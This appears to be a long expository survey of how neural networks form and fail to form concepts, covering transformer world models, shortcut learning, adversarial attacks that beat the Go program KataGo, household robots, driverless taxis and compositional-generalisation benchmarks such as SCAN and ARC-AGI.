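Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations, and two routes to different intersections should differ in at least one continuation. The networks often failed these tests. The map researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks also handled detours badly. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

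Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the network trained on random routes and reached a different diagnosis. They found a code for each intersection. When they added one of these codes and then supplied a move, the code for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. When they changed the taxi's position inside the network to a place beside its destination, the network finished the journey as if the taxi were there, in at least one test for 99.3% of intersections.

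The map was mostly right, but the network sometimes represented the current position incorrectly. The codes for 4,516 intersections are packed into a small space and overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, the code for a wrong intersection can become more active than the code for the right one. This happened mainly on unusually long journeys. In one test, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, and 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors.

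The overlap reflects which moves are legal at each intersection. For 91% of intersections, the code was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to any other group's average. If the network confuses an intersection with one that has a similar code, its next turn is therefore probably still legal. In terms of the earlier proof, training kept the most likely confusions where they do the least immediate harm, if harm is judged only by whether the next turn is legal. A legal turn may still take the taxi the wrong way if the network has mistaken its location.

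*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found that networks with more layers did much better on the taxi task. Its test journeys did not require planning further ahead than the training journeys did, so that planning failures would not be mistaken for errors in the map.

### Planets without Newton

A network may have the right information and still not build on it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with simulated planets. They trained a Transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million sequences, and it learned to predict orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

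F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A learner that already had Newton's concepts should need few examples, but the network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas that matched its predictions in five samples of solar systems and found five different ones. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

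The data may explain part of this failure. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit barely depends on that mass, so representing it would have done little to improve the network's predictions. This is the familiar problem of a distinction that hardly matters in training. The data can't explain the failure on distance, which the network could calculate from the positions.

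Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with Othello. They gave boards random yes-or-no labels, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for game records that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a Transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.70, the same as one without that training. The Othello-trained network scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, and the other scored 0.84.

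The trained network seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. In a related test, networks that had to reconstruct the whole board often got it wrong, but the boards they produced still had the right legal moves. Yet probes recover the board with 99% accuracy, which shows that the network encodes it. The reconstruction errors are consistent with the probe result if further training builds on whatever the original task made prominent, which was legal moves. Networks that scored better on the random-label tests also did better on new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more discs.

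### Comparing categories with people's

Everyday objects have no official state to check a network against, so researchers compare networks with people. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, which represents each object category as a list of 20 numbers. One part of the network turns this list into signals that strengthen or weaken units in another part, which then outputs the answer to a question such as "is this an apple?". Training adjusts both the lists and the network's weights.

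CATS Net's arrangement of objects by similarity resembles people's, but only weakly. It had a correlation of 0.29 with a model of people's similarity judgements and 0.14 with a model of brain-related features of meaning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures come from an average over 30 networks, and single networks usually scored below 0.1.

The arrangement has recognisable clusters for people, animals, trees, fruit and furniture. But the network also grouped some things in ways that a person sorting pictures for a supermarket would not, placing sweet peppers near sunflowers because of their colour and mushrooms near snails because they appear against similar backgrounds.

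Guo and colleagues also tested whether CATS Net could use a concept that came from outside the network. They trained it on 99 categories, using lists of numbers that another program had learned from text, and then gave it only the list for a hundredth category. It answered correctly an average of 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lists based on people's similarity judgements gave 69.7%, and lists translated from another CATS Net gave 72.9%. Since the network never saw a labelled example of the missing category, the three sources must share some structure.

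CATS Net learned how its hundred categories relate to one another, but it didn't discover the categories themselves, such as "apple". People had supplied them and labelled the pictures, and the image network that fed CATS Net had already learned from ImageNet's labels.

### Whether networks converge

If the world has natural divisions, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones. In 2024 Minyoung Huh's group went further with the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks grow more capable, their representations become more alike, even across images and text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. If so, designers' choices would have less and less influence on the representations large networks form.

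One way to test whether an image network and a language model organise concepts similarly is to compare nearest neighbours. With 1,000 captioned pictures, for example, researchers can find the ten pictures closest to each picture in the image network and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If the two lists share three items on average, that is far above the 0.1 expected by chance. Other methods compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

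*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the evidence that larger networks have more similar representations. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons, so the paper corrects for this by shuffling the items to measure what unrelated pairs would score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger networks largely disappeared from the global measures but remained for nearest neighbours. Larger networks are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the global trend because of how it treats the best score among many layers, and they consider the question open.

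Researchers also disagree about what any similarity between networks means. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models had a higher similarity score (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence.

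Human choices could also produce convergence. People photograph things that interest them and write captions about the same things. An image network and a language model might both represent dogs as closer to cats than to lorries because the animals really are more alike, or because people photograph and describe them in similar ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would need networks trained on data that people hadn't selected.

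### The same picture from different insides

Kumar and colleagues question whether good performance requires good concepts. They studied networks that each draw a single picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures and a program made small random changes to the networks behind them to produce the next 15. No one set a target, but one line of choices led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull, and its picture was effectively identical.

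The two networks were very different inside. The Picbreeder network represented the skull's symmetry in its early layers and had separate units for features such as the mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the second network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation "fractured" because it stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because unrelated concepts interfere with each other.

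Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3, released in 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025 an OpenAI image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but they argue that correct answers don't show that a model has unified its concepts, as the skull shows. This also makes their hypothesis hard to test from a model's outputs alone. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, says researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding of fractured representations and can't detect them from a network's training error.

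The skull example is a limited guide to large models because each network had to draw only one picture, so nothing rewarded it for a concept of symmetry that would also work for other faces. Gradient descent may also not be the main cause of the untidy representation. An earlier study that used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to aim for fixed target pictures also produced bloated networks. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters, because Picbreeder's visitors had found symmetry long before they found the skull. If they're right, the tidier representation owed a lot to human taste, even though nobody designed its parts.

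The results with unseen pairs are evidence against severe fracturing, at least in the tasks that McCoy and colleagues studied. If a model stored "dogs as subject" separately from "dogs as object", no equation could predict one from the other. The method's failure on arithmetic may be significant, since Kumar and colleagues also cite studies in which language models did arithmetic with separate rules that each covered a narrow range of numbers.

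Fracturing would matter most when a system has to learn from a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot's network represents glass in bus shelters separately from glass in shop doors. After crashing into a shelter, the robot might learn to slow down at shelters but still drive into the next shop door at full speed. If the network had a single concept of glass, one crash could be enough to teach the robot to slow down for both.

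## How learned representations cope with new scenes, places and opponents

If the delivery robot had learned about glass in bus shelters but not in shop doors, nobody would notice the gap until it reached a shop. The best evidence on brittleness therefore comes from learned systems working in conditions their training didn't cover. Weng and colleagues' outdoor network had only a mild test, on campus paths much like those it had learned from. Image classifiers, Go programs, household robots and driverless taxis have had harder tests.

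### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of neural networks come from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in training but not in new conditions. Networks learn shortcuts because training rewards any predictive feature, even one unrelated to the object. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes the typical result, in which a network relies on background or texture and so labels the same object differently in different surroundings.

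Suppose the delivery robot has to tell low kerbs, which it can climb, from high ones. In the city where it trains, low kerbs are usually beside pale paving and high kerbs beside dark asphalt, so ground colour indicates the right answer in 95% of pictures. The company then moves the robot to a city where colour indicates the right answer only 50% of the time. The network can also estimate a kerb's height from the image, and this estimate is right 90% of the time in both cities.

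| What the network relies on | Accuracy in the training city | Accuracy in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95% | 50% |
| Height | 90% | 90% |
| Both, weighted to suit the training data | 95% | 50% |

In the last row, a network with both cues does no better than a network with one. If the cues make independent errors, colour is right in about 68% of the training pictures where they disagree (0.095 out of 0.14). The best policy in the training city is therefore to follow colour every time, so height never changes an answer.

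Even with a perfect view of the kerb, a network may learn colour instead of height. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures and colour is misleading in 50 of them. A network that has learned only colour can reduce its average loss from 0.69, the loss for 50/50 guessing, to 0.20. Any further improvement depends on those 50 pictures, which a large network can memorise by accidental details such as a drain cover or a parked bicycle. Its training error then falls to zero although it has learned nothing about height. Testing it on new pictures from the same city won't reveal the shortcut, because colour matches the answer in 95% of those too.

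A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the relevant concept, such as height, in its middle layers but give it too little weight at the end. Researchers have tested this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko's group took networks trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and retrained only the final layer, using a balanced set of pictures. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to about 93%, because the earlier layers already held most of the information and the original final layer had put the boundary in the wrong place.

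### Photographs from elsewhere

In 2019 Benjamin Recht's group collected ImageNet-V2, a second ImageNet test set, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, tests networks on changes that happen in practice, such as a new hospital or a wildlife camera in a new place. In its tissue slides, a standard network detected tumours with about 93% accuracy at the hospitals it had trained on and about 70% at a new one.

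Much larger and more varied training sets narrowed some of these gaps. OpenAI's CLIP, also from 2021, learned from 400 million captioned web pictures. On the original ImageNet test it scored 76.2%, the same as a network trained on ImageNet's labels. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ImageNet network 25.2%. On objects photographed at unusual angles and in unusual places, the scores were 72.3% and 32.6%.

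Sketches were new to the ImageNet network, but the web is full of them, so they probably weren't new to CLIP. Some of the gap closed because developers added the unfamiliar conditions to the training data. Being able to learn from 400 million pictures is an advantage over hand-written programs, whose designers could never have worked through that many. But older tests that used unfamiliar images may no longer measure how well a network handles new ones, because the training data may now include similar images.

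The twelve networks in Siméoni and colleagues' 2025 comparison lost at most 9.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, less than the networks of 2019. The smaller loss may only reflect better recognition in general. If harder pictures multiply every network's error rate by 1.6, a network with 25% errors loses 15 points and one with 12% errors loses about 7, although both are equally robust to the change.

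### How to beat a superhuman Go program

When a network misclassifies a photograph, it's often hard to tell whether it lacked a concept or just couldn't see well enough. Go avoids this problem because the program receives the whole board and the rules never change. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing itself, with help from a few hand-designed input features, and was far better than any human.

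In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without look-ahead, by luring KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing couldn't change the result, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

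A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a weakness that was much harder to fix. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones of one colour by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones, and then surrounds the loop. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the loop.

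| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

When searching 4,096 positions per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million took more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker plays badly and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would almost never leave a human professional losing.

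David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposes an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board exchanges signals only with nearby points. Such a network could easily count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west.

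This works for groups shaped like a line or a tree, but in a closed loop the total can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again. A ring with two liberties could count as having four after a second lap and six after a third, so it would look safe when it was two moves from capture.

Counting correctly requires keeping track of which stones have already been counted, a check that Wu says programmers often forget too. Training would have done little to teach the network this check, since Wu estimates that large loops in danger arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. The misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the loop, even if the inner group remains surrounded, which supports this explanation. Wu was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right.

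Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested part of this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange signals directly. The program played at about the level of top professionals but was vulnerable to the same trap, so the neighbour-to-neighbour design of earlier networks can't be the whole cause. Rarity remains a good candidate. A comment on *Beyond the board* also attributes the weakness to rarity, and adds that skill in other large capturing races doesn't carry over well to loops.

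### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with loops, and they later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then gave their attacker more training against the repaired program, and it won again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later versions, and tried two defences of their own:

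| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on loops, version of May 2023 | Altered loop | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on loops, version of December 2023 | Altered loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on loops, version of December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on loops, version of May 2024 | Larger, oblong loop | 65,536 | 56% |
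| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Loop around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Loop on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a separate weakness in KataGo. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, then can't take a stone back because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions.

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds, the program could beat all eight earlier attackers, and new attacks needed more computing power or worked less well when the program looked further ahead. But the repairs covered only loops like those in training. To a person, the differences between the loops hardly matter, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against them. KataGo's knowledge of loops looks fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, since training on one shape did little to help it with the next.

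Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)", but the evidence from inside KataGo is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared its responses to two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed the loop in one of them. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions. KataGo therefore represents them differently, so the failure isn't aliasing in the strict sense, although the difference could just reflect the miscount itself. KataGo seems to lack a way of judging loops that works for any size and shape.

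KataGo's defeats are a serious problem for the claim that a learned representation can't miss a major aspect. No sensor was at fault, and the program had played an enormous number of games. Weng could fairly reply that KataGo's weights were frozen during play, and that a developmental machine would learn from its first defeat. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that update the program as an attack develops, but they didn't test any. But the failures of nine rounds of retraining suggest that learning from a defeat may protect only against the particular loop that caused it.

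### Robots in strangers' homes

Kitchens vary too much for any programmer to describe them all. Physical Intelligence built π0.5, a network that controls a robot using camera images and a written request such as "place the dishes in the sink". The network first generates the next step as text, such as "pick up the cup", and then produces the motor commands for it.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the *π0.5* model in three real homes that weren't in its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, taking about two to five minutes per task. They succeeded consistently, though the scoring gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%.

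The researchers also measured the effect of variety by training versions of the network on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, with the same number of examples for each version. In mock homes that none of them had seen, the average score generally rose with the number of places. The version with 104 places did about as well as one trained in the test homes.

Varied training data probably helps because it makes shortcuts unreliable, even if nobody has identified them. If dark asphalt goes with high kerbs in one city and low kerbs in another, a network gains little by relying on colour.

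Yet 104 places weren't enough without other data. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own account, shows what happened to the robot's success at moving named objects when the researchers left some of these sources out:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
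|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web pictures and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, so the unfamiliar objects may have been easier to handle. Comparing results down each column is more useful because it shows the effect of web data, which made almost no difference for familiar objects but added 20 points for unfamiliar ones. The robot could find a kind of object it had never handled largely because people had photographed and described such objects online.

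π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. Its arm could also hide a spill it was supposed to wipe, in which case the camera image no longer showed whether the counter was clean. More homes won't solve that kind of aliasing, but memory can. The successor in *π0.7* (2026) receives up to six earlier frames from each camera as well as the current one.

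*π0.7* also includes a direct test for shortcuts. In the training data, a robot clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so a network could learn to ignore the instruction and act on the scene alone. The researchers instead asked for the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The new model followed such reversed instructions much better than earlier models did. It also outperformed them by a wide margin in four kitchens and two bedrooms it hadn't seen, where it had to follow three to six instructions in a row.

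Changing the robot's body is another kind of shift. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although nobody had collected folding data on that machine. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), says its performance matched that of experienced human operators on their first attempt with the same arms.

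Figure, another Californian company, ran the largest recent trial in homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Figure counted a trial as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. This is a hard standard, because a robot that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time finishes all five in only 59% of trials.

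Other studies have reported lower success rates. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, success under changed conditions averaged 27% over eight tasks. The robot put bread on a plate in 73% of trials but never shook pepper the requested number of times. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) found that π0.5 succeeded in 24% of attempts at unseen tasks. It also scored zero on several tasks it had trained on, so novelty wasn't the only reason it failed.

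These robots can handle much more complex scenes than earlier ones, which worked with white blocks against a black background. But a household robot that fails nearly half its trials in new homes still needs someone nearby, and its failures are mostly harmless only because its tasks carry little risk.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi's failures can hurt people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, uses cameras, lidar and radar together in its taxis, so a mirror that fools the lidar doesn't necessarily fool the whole car. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles of driving, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer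 Serious Crashes* (2026).

Waymo's crash record differs between cities. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports the best results from Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest. Austin seems to have been an exception to the good overall result, judging by Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). In Los Angeles, crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor, according to Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*.

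This is strong evidence that a system with learned perception can work in an uncontrolled environment, but weaker evidence about rare situations, which contribute little to an average. For example, American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, but Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Nobody reported a collision, so these errors wouldn't have changed the crash rate.

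Waymo said it had installed a software fix across its fleet by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall that December. On 6 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

That doesn't prove the repair did nothing. Suppose there were ten incidents before the repair, and that it halved the rate per mile. If the fleet then drove three times as far as before, there would be 15 more incidents, and 60% of the total would come after a repair that worked reasonably well. But the cars clearly still made the mistake. Hawkins (2026) likewise notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that a software fix hasn't always resolved the problem.

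A camera can easily see a bus with its stop arm out, so the sensors probably didn't cause the failure. As with the policeman's hand signal, the image doesn't contain the rule that gives the stop arm its meaning. Driverless cars use both learned networks and hand-written rules, so it's unclear which failed.

In December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that the number of requests had caused delays. The cars had the right concept, but their cautious fallback failed because it depended on dark lights being rare, and a power cut produces hundreds at once.

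### Compared with hand-built systems

Anyone could find MYCIN's missing concept by reading its list of variables, which included none for a patient's death. KataGo had no such list. Professionals and amateurs used it from 2019 onwards, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with loops before they did. They found it by training an attacker with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Neither system gave any warning, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in games it was about to lose.

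In ordinary use, the learned systems fail less often than hand-built ones would in the same places. No robot running on hand-written rules has tidied bedrooms in dozens of strangers' homes. But how often a system fails depends on who chooses the situations it faces. If dangerous loops turn up in fewer than one game in 1,000, KataGo's blind spot has almost no effect on its results, but an opponent who builds a loop in every game can win nearly every time. Machines on pavements and roads mostly face situations between these extremes, because nobody is trying to trap them but rare conditions can still occur together.

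Hand-written and learned systems are also repaired differently. The hand-written rule about passing took effect immediately and stopped the first attack in all 1,000 test games, because "don't pass if it could change the result" covers every position. Retraining on loops required many more games and left gaps between the examples, whereas a few lines of ordinary code could count the liberties of any loop correctly. However, somebody has to understand a fault before writing a rule for it, and the rules need upkeep, as XCON's did. Adding more homes to π0.5's training data improved its performance in kitchens that nobody had analysed, without a rule for any particular drawer or sink.

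## How learned representations cope with new rules and combinations

A household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen still does a job it knows, such as putting dishes in a sink. Abstract tasks can change the job itself, by requiring a rule the system has never used or a new combination of familiar parts. The ability to handle such combinations is called compositional generalisation. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, many researchers expected symbolic systems to be better at this, because a rule for "do x twice" applies to any x.

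### Jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). SCAN is a small artificial language in which every command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice and run" means JUMP JUMP RUN. "Turn right twice and jump around left" means two right turns, followed by four repetitions of a left turn and a jump.

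A few rules generate the whole language. The verbs, directions and words such as "around" form 34 basic phrases. Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. Each of these is a complete command, and "and" or "after" can join any two of them, so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random selection of commands, the networks got nearly all the others right. In a harder test, the training data included every command without "jump", plus "jump" by itself. The networks had to carry out the other 7,706 commands containing the word, such as "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that networks that averaged 100% on the random test averaged only 12.5% on this one.

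The networks scored much higher, about 90%, when "turn left" was the command that appeared only by itself in training. Many other commands, such as "walk left", include a left turn, so the networks had already been trained to produce left turns in combination with other actions.

The networks may have failed on "jump" because they had seen too little of the word. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore tested new combinations of words that had each appeared many times in training. For example, the training data contained "around left" and many right turns, but never "around right". The networks failed this test too.

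As with "green" and "grue", the rules "jump can be repeated like any other verb" and "jump only ever occurs alone" fit the training data equally well. Researchers have biased networks towards the first rule through practice and network design.

### Practice on many small grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave an ordinary Transformer practice at learning new languages. The training procedure has four steps:

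1. A program makes up a small grammar. For example, "dax" could mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle, and "fep" could mean "three times".
2. The network receives some instructions with their answers, such as "wif fep" with three green circles, and a new instruction, such as "dax fep".
3. It produces an answer, and gradient descent adjusts its weights towards the correct one, three red circles.
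4. The program makes up another grammar, in which "dax" might mean "three times" and "fep" a blue circle.

The meaning of "dax" keeps changing, so memorising it doesn't help. To lower its error over about 100,000 grammars, the network has to work out the meanings from the examples it has just received and combine them. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network a grammar it hadn't seen. It got about four in five answers right, roughly the same as people, and made some of the same kinds of mistake. Of the seven models they compared, only this one was both as systematic and as flexible as people. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid.

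A similar procedure produced error rates below 1% on the "jump" and "around right" tests. This version kept changing which action each verb stood for during training, so the network had to learn that "twice" repeats whatever comes before it. However, the network failed completely on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, because it had only practised giving words new meanings.

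So the failures of 2018 didn't reveal a fixed limit of neural networks. People still chose the kinds of rule the grammars could contain, even though nobody wrote a definition of "dax" into this network.

### Passing on only the relations

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, describe networks whose design biases them toward relations between objects. A relational bottleneck passes information about these relations to the part of the network that reasons, and blocks information about the objects themselves.

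Suppose a network receives pictures of a dog, a cat and the same dog again, and represents the dog as (1, 0) and the cat as (0, 1). It compares two pictures by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. This gives 0 for the first and second pictures, 1 for the first and third, and 0 for the second and third. If the pictures instead show a plane, a car and the same plane, with codes (0.6, 0.8) for the plane and (0.8, −0.6) for the car, the comparisons are again 0, 1 and 0. If only these three numbers go forward, the rest of the network receives the same input for both sequences, so anything it learns about one applies to the other.

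In one experiment, networks had to learn patterns like this from pictures of up to 100 different objects. When all the objects appeared in training, most of the networks did well. When the networks trained on only five objects and were tested on the other 95, only the one with the bottleneck still did well. Similar networks without a bottleneck also needed about ten times as much training data.

The bottleneck causes aliasing by design, which helps only when the objects' identities don't matter. The delivery robot could use it to learn that two panels look the same, but not that either is made of glass. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning isn't purely relational, and suggest letting some information about the objects through. By the earlier standard, the bottleneck is a general bias because it doesn't refer to any particular concept.

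### Changing the names and numbers

Language models don't have a strict bottleneck of this kind, so details that shouldn't matter can affect their answers. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh's group at Apple tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic problems into templates and varies the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the same problem, and usually fell when the numbers changed.

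A harder version added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The problem also mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five and got 185. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65% across the models tested.

These results are out of date, since newer models have helped to prove open conjectures in mathematics. The tests also measured only whether a model recognises a familiar kind of problem when its form is changed. A harder test requires the model to work out an unfamiliar rule.

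### A new rule in every puzzle

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for this purpose in 2019. Its successors are called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. Every pair follows the same unstated rule, and the solver has to apply it to another grid and get every cell right.

Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

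| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 1 1 1 0 | 2 0 2 2 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 4 0 0 1 1 0 | 4 0 0 4 4 0 |
| Test | 7 0 1 0 1 1 | ? |

Most people would say the 1s take the colour of the first cell, which gives 7 0 7 0 7 7. But the rule "only the longest block of 1s changes colour" also fits both examples, and gives 7 0 1 0 7 7. A well-made puzzle would include a third example that fits only one of these rules. Even with that example, the solver has to see the row as a marker and some blocks, rather than as six separate numbers.

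The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, basic abilities people have very early in life. These include recognising objects that hold together and persist, counting small numbers, understanding simple geometry such as symmetry, and recognising that some things act towards goals. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. Memorised answers should be useless because each puzzle has its own rule and the makers keep the test puzzles off the web.

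The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder for machines, but people can still solve it without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it. A typical person scores about 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

Symbolic methods ought to suit these puzzles, because most of the rules would fit in a short program. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network that searches for programs that describe the examples compactly, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of only $0.000035 per puzzle, but learned systems now score several times as high.

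### Games without instructions

By early 2026 the best models were solving most of the grid puzzles, and in March the ARC Prize Foundation released a third version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small turn-based games that also rely only on core knowledge. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The player is not told what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win, and has to find out by trying things.

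The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it uses. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the median for people who completed that level.

These results show how quickly scores rose on both tests:

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3: 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | | Best model: 0.51% |
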